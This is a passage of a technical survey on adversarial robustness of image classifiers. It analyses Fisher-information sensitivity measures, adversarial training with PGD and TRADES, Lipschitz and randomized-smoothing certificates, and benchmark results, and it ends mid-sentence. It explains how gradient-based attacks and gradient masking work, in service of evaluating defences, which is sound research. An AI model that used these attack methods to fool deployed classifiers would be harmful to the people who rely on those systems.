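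For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the sum over classes with random draws of labels, using about a fifth as many draws as classes. This cut computing time with power iteration from about 48 seconds to about 3. The estimate is least reliable where the network is confident, because unlikely labels contribute most of the Fisher information there. For a logistic feature with p = 0.99, the unlikely outcome accounts for 99% of Φ(x), and 200 draws miss it about 13% of the time.

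### Trace, largest eigenvalue and random directions

If u is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random, the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d. The average sensitivity to noise in a random direction is therefore the trace, Φ(x), divided by d, and d is large for an image.

The trace is much closer to the largest eigenvalue. It is the sum of the eigenvalues, of which at most K − 1 are nonzero for a K-class output, so

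λ_max ≤ Φ(x) ≤ (K − 1)λ_max.

With two classes, the trace equals the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. With ten, the trace reaches its upper limit of 9λ_max only when the nine eigenvalues that can be nonzero are all equal. The table shows the two extremes for a CIFAR-10 image with λ_max = 1.

| Measure | One nonzero eigenvalue | Nine equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | 1 |
| Trace, Φ(x) | 1 | 9 |
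| Average over random directions | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

For a ten-class classifier, the trace Φ(x) is at most nine times the largest eigenvalue λ_max, so the two measures can rank two such networks differently at an input only if their traces there differ by less than a factor of nine. A low trace also guarantees a low λ_max, so someone who uses the trace won't overlook a sensitive direction, though they may judge a network sensitive when no single direction is. For a continuous feature with many components, such as T = AX + N, the trace can be as much as d times λ_max.

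Random noise, by contrast, can miss the sensitive direction almost completely. Suppose F(x) has rank one with λ_max = 1 and d = 3,072. A perturbation of length 0.5 along v₁ has a quadratic term of 0.125. A random perturbation of the same length averages 0.00004, because usually only about 1/√3,072, or 1.8%, of its length lies along v₁, and the quadratic term depends on the square of that component. To match the perturbation along v₁ on average, the noise would have to be 55 times longer, which would change a typical pixel value by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A network can therefore withstand heavy noise and still respond strongly to a small perturbation chosen by an adversary.

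Zhang and colleagues confuse λ_max with Φ(x) when they average the KL divergence over Gaussian noise of variance σ². They obtain ½σ²λ_max, but the average of the quadratic term is ½σ²Φ(x).

The same geometry undermines their method for networks whose gradients are unavailable. It estimates the sensitivity in a random direction u from the output probabilities at x + hu and x − hu, for a small h such as 0.001, then repeats this for many directions and takes the largest result as λ_max. They name the procedure after Hutchinson, whose method averages such results to estimate a trace. Averaging works well for that purpose, but taking the maximum rarely finds v₁. In their test with random matrices, 10,000 inputs and ten classes, the best of 1,000 random directions fell 99.8% short of the true eigenvalue. Random vectors in the ten-dimensional space of P fell only 14% short, but forming P requires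 gradients. On CIFAR-100, their estimate was 0.0032 without gradients and 0.73 with them. Someone without gradients could instead recover every score by changing one input value at a time, using two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Penalties and scores

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, wanted to add a multiple of λ_max to the training loss. They considered F(x) too large to handle and had no formula for its largest eigenvalue, so they made two substitutions. One was to use the trace, an upper bound on λ_max. The other was to replace F(x) with a K-by-K matrix G, which they obtained by differentiating with respect to the output probabilities instead of the input. G is diagonal with entries 1/p_k, so their penalty is

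1/p₁ + … + 1/p_K.

The two matrices are related by F(x) = SᵀGS, where S is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the input. Dropping S removes all information about how the output depends on the input. A network that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for every input has zero Fisher information, but its penalty is 11.1. For a logistic feature, the penalty equals 1/(p(1 − p)), so for a given w it moves in the wrong direction, rising as the Fisher information falls. It increases from 4 at p = 0.5 to 101 at p = 0.99.

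Shen and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded less often after training with the penalty, but this is no evidence that a small eigenvalue caused the improvement. The penalty pulls the output towards equal probabilities, much like label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly softened labels. Shen and colleagues regard very confident outputs as vulnerable, whereas Zhang and colleagues regard them as robust.

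Zhang and colleagues use λ_max as a score that doesn't depend on the choice of attack. They propose averaging either λ_max over a set of inputs, where lower is better, or 1/λ_max, where higher is better. The two averages can give opposite rankings, because a few tiny eigenvalues dominate the average of the reciprocals. Suppose λ_max is 1 and 0.0001 at two inputs for network A, and 0.1 at both for network B. The average of λ_max is about 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, which favours B, but the average of 1/λ_max is about 5,000 for A and 10 for B, which favours A. Averaging λ_max fits the argument about adversaries better, since low sensitivity at one input shouldn't make up for high sensitivity at another.

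They also bound λ_max in terms of the network's layers. Their Theorem 3 states that

λ_max ≤ max_k p_k(1 − p_k) ‖J‖₂²,

where J is the Jacobian of the logits and ‖J‖₂, its spectral norm, is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The constant is wrong. Take two classes with p = (½, ½) and let the inputs themselves be the logits, so that J is the identity. Then F(x) has ¼ on its diagonal and −¼ elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is ½. The stated bound is ¼. The same setup with ten equally likely classes gives an eigenvalue of 0.1 and a bound of 0.09. Their appendix proves the theorem with an extra factor of 2, which is correct and makes the bound exact in the two-class example.

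The missing factor doesn't affect how Zhang and colleagues rank architectures, but their formulas don't establish the ranking without the size of the weights. They bound ‖J‖₂ by combining the norms of the layers, and conclude that ViT-B-16, a transformer, should tend to be the most robust of four networks, followed by the convolutional networks ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121, in that order. If every weight norm is 1, their layer counts give bounds of 1 for VGG16, about 2,000 for ResNet18, 160 million for ViT-B-16 and 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet121, which would put VGG16 first and ViT-B-16 third. Even with the true weights, a higher upper bound wouldn't show that a network is more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is only a trend and may not hold in practice.

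### Which way along the eigenvector

The quadratic form has the same value for δ and −δ, so the leading eigenvector doesn't determine which way to move along its line, although the direction matters a great deal for the loss. Suppose the logistic feature with ‖w‖ = 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, so that the loss is 0.105. A step of length 0.5 along the eigenvector has a quadratic term of 0.045 in either direction. One direction lowers the probability to 0.77 and raises the loss to 0.264, while the other raises the probability to 0.96 and lowers the loss to 0.040.

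Zhao and colleagues deal with this by checking the loss at x + δ and switching to −δ if the loss has not risen. Wei and colleagues leave this check out. Their training method computes v₁ from P for each image and adds the copy

x + ε sign(v₁)

to the training set with the original label, where sign(v₁) replaces each positive entry of v₁ with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Numerical software may return either v₁ or −v₁, so some of the copies may be easier to classify than the originals. Correcting this would cost almost nothing. To first order, a step δ changes the loss by −δᵀq_y, where q_y is the score of the correct class, and the algorithm has already computed q_y as a column of Q.

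With two classes, every score is a multiple of the same vector, so v₁ is parallel to the gradient of the loss. With the right sign, the attack by Zhao and colleagues is therefore a step along that gradient. With more classes, v₁ and the gradient can point in different directions. In the three-class example above, they are perpendicular if the first class is correct, so a step along v₁ in either direction doesn't change the loss to first order.

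### Budgets in the maximum norm

The proof that v₁ is the best direction assumes a Euclidean budget, but Wei and colleagues train with a maximum-norm budget of ε = 8/255. The perturbations allowed under that budget form a cube, and δᵀF(x)δ is largest at one of its corners, where every entry of δ is ε or −ε. The step ε sign(v₁) is a corner, but not necessarily the best one.

It is the best one if F(x) has rank one. Then F(x) = qqᵀ for some vector q and δᵀF(x)δ = (qᵀδ)², which is largest when each entry of δ has the same sign as the matching entry of q. This covers every two-class output. With three classes it can fail, for example if

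F(x) = 0.04aaᵀ + 1.5bbᵀ, with a = (10, 1, −1) and b = (0, 1, 1).

Since a and b are perpendicular, they are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4.08 and 3. The leading eigenvector, a, has signs (1, 1, −1), and the quadratic form at that corner is 5.76ε². At the corner (1, 1, 1) it is 10ε². Nearly all of a's length is in its first entry, so the signs of δ's other two entries have little effect on its inner product with a but a large effect on its inner product with b. A natural repair is to repeatedly replace δ with ε sign(F(x)δ), which never lowers the quadratic form, but in this example δ stays at the (1, 1, −1) corner.

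λ_max is also an unreliable score against a maximum-norm adversary, even when F(x) has rank one and the best corner is easy to find. Compare two classifiers with λ_max = 1 on images with 3,072 values. The first responds to a single value, and the second responds equally to all of them. The best corner gives a quadratic form of ε² for the first and 3,072ε² for the second. A Euclidean adversary could do equal damage to both to second order, but an adversary who may change every value by ε gains far more from the second.

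### The worst direction at a point

Zhang and colleagues describe λ_max as a measure of worst-case sensitivity, but the worst case is only over directions. F(x) depends only on the probabilities and their gradients at x, so λ_max is a local criterion, like Φ(x).

For example, suppose two classifiers take a single input, and their logits at x + δ are 2 + δ and 2 + δ − 300δ². At δ = 0, both logits have value 2 and slope 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 0.105 for both classifiers. As δ moves away from 0, the first classifier's prediction doesn't change until δ = −2, while the second's changes at δ = −0.08. If perturbations of size up to 0.1 are allowed, only the first is robust at x.

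Zhao and colleagues also tested an iterative version of their attack, which takes a small step, recomputes the leading eigenvector at the new point and repeats. This uses information from beyond x, so it can follow a sensitive direction as it changes. It still searches along only one path, so if it fails to change the answer, another perturbation within the budget may succeed.

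## The case for worst-case criteria over a finite budget

An adversary who may change an input by up to ε can use the whole budget at once, so low sensitivity to infinitesimal changes doesn't rule out a damaging change of size ε. On the worst-case view, robustness means that a security claim holds for every perturbation the adversary may use.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) turned this view into a training method. Earlier researchers had mostly designed defences against particular attacks, with no guarantee that those attacks found the most damaging perturbation. The method starts from an attack model, which specifies the perturbations the adversary may use, and trains the network against the worst of them.

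### The robust risk

The robust risk is the average over inputs of the largest loss within the budget:

ρ(θ) = E[max L(θ, X + δ, Y)], with the maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. Like Φ(T|X), ρ(θ) averages over inputs, but it does not average over perturbations. It also contains no derivative at x, so ε can be as large as the adversary's real budget.

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ρ(θ) is 1 minus the robust accuracy. This loss has no useful gradient, so Mądry and colleagues train with cross-entropy, which still guarantees a level of robust accuracy when ρ(θ) is low enough. When the model answers wrongly, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.693. By Markov's inequality, the largest loss reaches 0.693 on at most a fraction ρ(θ)/0.693 of inputs. A robust risk of 0.07 therefore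 implies a robust accuracy of at least about 90%.

Another advantage of robust accuracy is that it depends only on the reported class. Doubling the weights of a logistic feature can lower Φ(x), but it doesn't change robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training

Minimising ρ(θ) requires the worst perturbation at every training input. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for a maximum-norm budget repeats the step

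δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y))).

Each step uses the sign of the gradient because, among all steps that change each value by at most α, this one increases the loss most to first order. Clipping then keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. After several steps, the training algorithm updates the weights using the loss at x + δ instead of x. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if δ is the only exact maximiser, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ then equals the gradient of the loss at δ.

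An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε, which can overshoot. Suppose a two-class classifier with one input has the logit 2 − 100δ + 1,000δ² for the correct class and 0 for the other. With ε = 0.1, the single step goes to δ = 0.1, where the logit is 2 again and the classifier is still correct. PGD with α = 0.02 reaches δ = 0.04 after two steps, where the logit is −0.4 and the classifier is wrong.

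PGD can also fail by stopping at a local maximum of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. The guarantee from Markov's inequality does not apply to a PGD estimate of ρ(θ).

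Within a small Euclidean budget ε, the largest loss exceeds the loss at x by about ε‖s(y, x)‖₂, where ‖s(y, x)‖₂ is the length of the score of the correct label. Φ(x) is the average square of this length over labels drawn from the model. So when ε is small, adversarial training also penalizes the score, but it uses the label in the data and the length instead of its square.

### TRADES and its small-budget limit

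Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. With the KL divergence as the measure of change, which *THAT* (2021) confirms as the usual choice for more than two classes, the objective is

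E[−log p(Y|X) + κ max KL(p(·|X), p(·|X + δ))], with the maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The constant κ sets the weight of robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues write the second term with a general loss and use cross-entropy in their experiments. For a fixed network, cross-entropy and KL divergence have the same worst δ, because the cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of p(·|x), which does not depend on δ.

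The divergence is the same one that led to F(x), except that TRADES evaluates it at a finite distance. Let M(ε) be its maximum over a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x. The quadratic term ½δᵀF(x)δ is largest along the leading eigenvector, where it equals ½ε²λ_max. For small ε, the remainder R₃(δ) is at most Cε³ in size for some constant C, so M(ε) differs from ½ε²λ_max by at most Cε³. Dividing by ε² and letting ε shrink gives

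M(ε)/ε² → ½λ_max.

With a very small Euclidean budget, TRADES therefore penalises the average of λ_max. At larger budgets, its penalty also depends on R₃, which F(x) leaves out. For the logistic feature with ‖w‖ = 2 and p = 0.9, the quadratic term at ε = 0.5 is 0.045 and the largest divergence is 0.059.

Close to x, the search for δ also reduces to finding the leading eigenvector of F(x). The gradient of the divergence is zero at δ = 0, so Zhang, Xing and colleagues start from a small random perturbation, where the gradient is about F(x)δ. A Euclidean gradient step of size η replaces δ with (I + ηF(x))δ, and rescaling the result to length ε makes this a form of power iteration. Repeating the step finds the eigenvector without computing F(x).

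The TRADES experiments used a maximum-norm budget, under which the quadratic term is largest at a corner of the cube, so the limit can be up to d times as large. Classes that the model considers very unlikely remain a weakness. *THAT* notes that they can account for most of the TRADES penalty when there are many of them, and the logistic feature with p = 0.99 showed that they can also dominate Fisher information.

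### Upper bounds, lower bounds and local measures

No practical method computes the robust accuracy of a large network exactly, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack gives an upper bound. If PGD changes the answer on 40% of inputs, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower this figure. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer at a given input. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound, because inputs without a certificate may still be robust.

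Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with several attacks at a maximum-norm budget of 0.031. Its accuracy was 81.2% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, 61.4% under DeepFool, 56.6% under PGD with 20 steps and 56.4% under PGD with 1,000 steps. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy at that budget, so the lowest is the tightest and makes the 81.2% figure of little use.

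An attack's bound can also be far from the truth if the network's gradients are uninformative. Zhang, Xing and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that relied on this effect, known as gradient masking. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to get around it, the accuracy of these defences fell to between 0% and 15%. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks, so that the result depends less on how well someone tunes a single attack.

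A local measure such as λ_max gives neither bound by itself. It gives no lower bound because classifiers with the same λ_max at x can change their answers at very different distances, as the pair with logits 2 + δ and 2 + δ − 300δ² did. It gives no upper bound because λ_max can be high even when no attack can succeed. For example, a classifier could have a logit of 2 + 0.001 sin(100,000δ) for the correct class and 0 for the other. The first logit's slope at δ = 0 is 100 and λ_max is about 1,050, but that logit never falls below 1.999, so no perturbation changes the answer. A bound based on Fisher information also requires a limit on how it varies away from x.

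### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose this holds for the vector of logits f(x), with Euclidean distances, and let y be the reported class. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius

C(x) = (f_y(x) − max f_j(x)) / (√2 L), with the maximum over the other classes j.

The √2 comes from comparing two logits. The difference f_y − f_j is the inner product of f with a vector that has 1 in place y, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. No other class can have a larger logit than y while this bound is less than the gap at x between f_y and the largest other logit.

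With two classes, one can bound the logit difference directly and drop the √2. For the logistic feature with ‖w‖ = 2 and p = 0.9, the difference is log 9 = 2.197 and its Lipschitz constant is 2. Dividing the first by the second gives a radius of 1.10, the exact distance to the decision boundary. Doubling w doubles both the difference and its Lipschitz constant, so the radius doesn't change.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer at x stays the same nearby, even if that answer is wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers.

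A useful L is hard to find. The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, and common activation functions have the constant 1. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid L for the network, but it is often far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. Each layer has the constant 2, so the product is 4. Together, though, the layers multiply both inputs by only 0.2, so the certified radius is 20 times smaller than L = 0.2 would give.

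Researchers therefore build networks from layers that limit this loss. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so multiplying the constants of those layers does not loosen the bound. It replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some of the features by one position and also preserve length. The whole network then has L = 1, and certifying an input takes one pass through it. The training loss still has to favour a wide gap between the logits, because tiny gaps give certificates that are correct but close to zero.

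A Lipschitz bound L also limits local sensitivity. The largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most ½, so λ_max ≤ L²/2 at every input. But a low λ_max at the data points does not imply a small Lipschitz constant, because the slope between those points can still be large.

### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid Lipschitz constants of the network altogether. They take any classifier, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed one that reports the class the base classifier gives most often for x + σN, where N is standard normal noise. Let p_A be the probability of this class and p_B that of the runner-up. Let z(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean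 length below

R = (σ/2)(z(p_A) − z(p_B)).

With two classes, z(p_B) = −z(p_A) and the radius becomes σz(p_A). The proof shows that, among all base classifiers that output A with probability p_A at x, the easiest to attack is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Moving x towards this boundary by ‖δ‖₂ shifts the noise by ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations, so class A keeps a probability above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σz(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16.

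The radius is the largest provable from p_A and p_B alone, but a particular network is usually not the worst case, so its true radius may be larger. The noise also limits local sensitivity. The noisy input x + σN has the Fisher matrix I/σ², and processing it cannot increase sensitivity in any direction, so a single answer from the base classifier has λ_max ≤ 1/σ² at every x.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They use a lower confidence limit in place of p_A, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, this limit stays just below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying an ImageNet image took them 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that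 replacing much of the sampling with an analytic approximation makes certification nearly ten times faster.

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Pensia and colleagues mention this loss when they motivate their own approach.

### Current figures

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently lead certified robustness for Euclidean budgets, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Upper bounds from AutoAttack are available for many more models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such models with ordinary networks, and *Auto-ART* (2026) lists several from the public leaderboard RobustBench as of March 2026. The table lists some of these results alongside certified ones. The first CIFAR-10 row covers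 a range of models, and every other row covers a single model.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Type of bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 82–94% | 27–64% | Upper | *VanillaBench* |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | Upper | *VanillaBench* |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Lower | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | Lower | Hu and colleagues |
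| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | Upper | *VanillaBench* |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Lower | Hu and colleagues |

The entries in *Auto-ART* reach 66.1% in the first row's setting, slightly above the range in *VanillaBench*. For comparison, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy at 0.42 is more than 30 points below the accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 0.5. Loose certificates may explain part of this gap, but the networks also differ, and a design that allows certification restricts what a network can learn. On ImageNet, the Lipschitz network with two billion weights certifies 22.4% of images at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at that radius in 2019 using smoothing, on a sample of 500 images. Their certificates hold only with high probability and need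 many passes per image, whereas the Lipschitz certificates are deterministic and need one.

### The costs of a worst-case criterion

Supporters of this view accept that computing the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Adversarial training, which uses only an approximate maximum, typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Zhang, Xing and colleagues.

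It also lowers clean accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, raising κ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. In 2026, *VanillaBench* still finds that robust CIFAR-10 models at the maximum-norm budget of 8/255 are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

The size of the budget can cause some of this conflict. Zhang, Xing and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. With a budget of ε, a classifier that labels every strip correctly has a robust error of 100%, because every input lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. The constant classifier scores better because the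 perturbations can change the correct label, not only the classifier's answer. If the budget were a tenth of the strip width, the correct classifier would be robust on about 80% of inputs.

Accuracy under one budget is weak evidence of accuracy under another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 architecture had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. The choice of norm matters just as much. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean certificate of radius 108/255 covers every perturbation that changes each value by up to 108/(255√3,072), or about 2/255, which is a quarter of the usual maximum-norm budget. Mądry and colleagues chose the maximum norm as a rough stand-in for what people perceive as the same image and left better definitions of similarity to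 future research.

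## From infinitesimal to finite perturbations

F(x) depends only on derivatives at x, whereas an adversary can move the input a fixed distance, to x + δ. A classifier's answer can therefore change well within the perturbation budget even when F(x) is almost zero. Fisher information does give a guarantee for finite perturbations if it has a known upper bound along the whole path from x to x + δ.

### The Taylor remainder

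In the expansion KL = ½δᵀF(x)δ + R₃(δ), everything that F(x) misses is in the remainder R₃(δ). Suppose that, within a distance ε of x, the third derivative of the divergence along any straight line through x is at most C in size. Taylor's theorem then gives

|R₃(δ)| ≤ Cε³/6.

A known C would make Lemma 8 of Pensia and colleagues usable at a stated budget. The argument behind the lemma limits the fall in the margin to √(2KL), so the reported class stays the same if

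m(x)² > ε²λ_max + Cε³/3.

With a margin of 0.8 and λ_max = 1, this condition covers perturbations of length up to 0.80 if C is 0, 0.72 if C is 1, and 0.26 if C is 100.

Steep classifiers make C large. For a logistic feature with slope k = ‖w‖, λ_max is at most k²/4, while C can be as large as 0.096k³. Doubling the slope multiplies the bound on the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. In a deep network, the slopes of successive layers multiply, so C can be very large even if each layer is moderately steep.

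Networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), may have no finite C, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Suppose the logit difference between two classes is 2 at x, falls at a rate of 0.1 until δ = 0.02, and then falls at a rate of 30. The classes become equally probable at δ = 0.087. The KL divergence there is 0.33, but the quadratic term is only 0.000004, because F(x) is computed from the gentle slope before the kink.

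Zhang and colleagues give an explicit bound. If no third partial derivative of the divergence exceeds M, then

|R₃(δ)| ≤ Md³‖δ‖∞³/6.

For a CIFAR-10 image and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, the right-hand side is about 149,000M, so M would have to be below 0.00000007 to keep it below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate M. Three of the four networks they test (VGG16, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) use ReLU, so their assumption fails wherever a perturbation crosses a kink.

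They also measured the remainder on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using adversarially trained networks and perturbations of at most 8/255 per value. It ranged from 0.000027 for the transformer ViT-B-16 to 0.0017 for DenseNet121. They compared these values with λ_max and concluded that the error can be ignored. But the remainder should be compared with the term it corrects, ½δᵀF(x)δ, which can be much smaller than λ_max. They report the size of the perturbations but not their direction, which affects this comparison. If every value changed by 8/255 with a random sign, the quadratic term would average ½(8/255)²Φ(x). For ResNet18, with λ_max = 0.77 and ten classes, this average is between 0.0004 and 0.0034. The measured remainder was 0.0007, so it would be from 20% to 180% of the quadratic term. For ViT-B-16 it would be at most 9%. Neither result would rule out a larger remainder in the directions an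 adversary would choose.

### The size of real budgets

Changes that are hard to see in any single pixel can add up to a large perturbation of the whole image. If an adversary changes each of d values by ε, the perturbation has Euclidean length ε√d.

| Images | Values per image | Change per value | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
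| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

For a logistic feature, the quadratic formula is reliable only while the logit changes by much less than 1. A step of length 1.74 along w changes the logit by 1.74k, so the slope k would have to be well below 0.57. But Φ(x) never exceeds k²/4, so a logistic feature with Φ(x) = 0.77 has a slope of at least 1.75, and the same step would change its logit by at least 3. An adversary constrained by the maximum norm can't always take a step of this length along w, but can when every entry of w has the same absolute value.

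### Saturation

The local formula fails most clearly for a logistic feature, which has no kinks or oscillations. If the feature has slope k and the input is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, the reported class has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−k)), and Φ(x) = k²p(1 − p).

| Slope k | p at the input | Φ at the input | Φ at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 | 1 |
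| 5 | 0.993 | 0.166 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000008 | 100 |

All five classifiers have the same decision boundary, so they assign the same class to every input. At x, each is robust to any perturbation shorter than 1, but not if the budget exceeds 1. Yet Φ(x) is about 240,000 times higher for k = 1 than for k = 20.

As k grows, the sensitivity concentrates near the boundary. Φ exceeds half its peak only within 1.76/k of the boundary, or 0.18 for k = 10. An input at a distance of 1 lies far outside this band, where the probabilities hardly change. At k = 10, moving this input by 2, across the boundary, gives a KL divergence of about 10, whereas the quadratic formula predicts 0.009.

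The same thing can happen in a deep network. For a confident classifier, Zhang and colleagues derive the approximation

λ_max ≈ exp(−g)‖∇g‖₂²,

where g is the gap between the largest logit and a competing one. Doubling all the logits multiplies the squared gradient by four but also squares exp(−g). If g was 10, λ_max falls by a factor of about 5,500, and every reported class stays the same. Their own measurements show signs of this effect. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the average of 1/λ_max was 97,686, so at least one input had a λ_max of about 0.00001 or less, although the average of λ_max was 0.09.

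Saturation can also make gradient-based attacks fail, which is a form of gradient masking. At k = 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so a gradient computed from the rounded value is zero.

### Confidence and stability

The observation by Pensia and colleagues that a Fisher penalty encourages confident predictions is only half true for a single input and a fixed boundary. If the input is at distance s from the boundary, its logit is z = ks and

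Φ(x) = z²p(1 − p)/s².

The penalty rises with z until z reaches 2.4, where p is 0.92, and then falls. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore makes the classifier less steep if p is below 0.92 and steeper if p is above it. The usual cross-entropy loss also makes the classifier steeper on inputs it already classifies correctly. Once the loss has pushed p past 0.92, the penalty adds to this effect instead of opposing it.

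This does not happen if the inputs are spread evenly from −L to L around the boundary. Some inputs then always lie in the sensitive band, and the average Fisher information over all inputs is close to k/(2L) for large k, so the penalty rises with the slope, as intended. A saturated classifier has a low penalty only if few inputs lie near the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that individual inputs are stable and robust in regions of high confidence, and that small perturbations easily change the answer in regions of nearly equal probabilities. A logistic feature of slope 200 at a distance of 0.1 from its boundary has p = 0.999999998 and Φ(x) = 0.00008, while one of slope 0.1 at a distance of 10 has p = 0.73 and Φ(x) = 0.002. The first looks more robust by both confidence and Φ(x), but its boundary is a hundred times closer.

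High confidence implies stability when there is a limit on how steep the classifier is between x and the boundary. If p is 0.99995, the logit is about 10, so if the logit's slope never exceeds 10, the boundary is at least about 1 away. Fisher information can provide such a limit, but only if the limit holds along the whole path.

### Integrating along the path

To get a finite guarantee, follow the square roots of the probabilities as the input moves from x to x + δ. Let a run from 0 to 1, so that the input on the way is x + aδ. By the chain rule,

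d/da √p(t|x+aδ) = ½ √p(t|x+aδ) · δᵀs(t, x+aδ),

where s is the score. Squaring this and summing over the outcomes t gives

¼ δᵀF(x+aδ)δ.

The factor of 4 between this sum and Fisher information is standard. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024) takes the derivative of the square root of the density and defines Fisher information as four times the integral of that derivative's outer product with itself. This definition requires only a first derivative.

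The square roots form a vector, and the calculation shows that it moves at a speed of ½√(δᵀF(x+aδ)δ). Its end point can't be further from its starting point than the distance it has travelled, so

‖√p(·|x+δ) − √p(·|x)‖₂ ≤ ½ ∫₀¹ √(δᵀF(x+aδ)δ) da.

The left-hand side is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which some authors divide by √2. The inequality has no remainder term and holds at every distance. It requires the square roots of the probabilities to be continuous along the path and differentiable except at isolated points, so the kinks of ReLU are allowed. It fails for the feature that is uniform between x and x + 1, because that density jumps.

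A slightly better version uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. The vector of square roots therefore always has length 1 and moves on the surface of a sphere. The angle between its start and end can't exceed the length of the path either. Twice this angle is the Fisher–Rao distance, for which Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, derive the formula

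d_FR = 2 arccos Σₖ √(pₖ(x) pₖ(x+δ)).

With two classes, this is equal to 2|arcsin√p(x+δ) − arcsin√p(x)|, where p is the probability of either class. The inequality becomes

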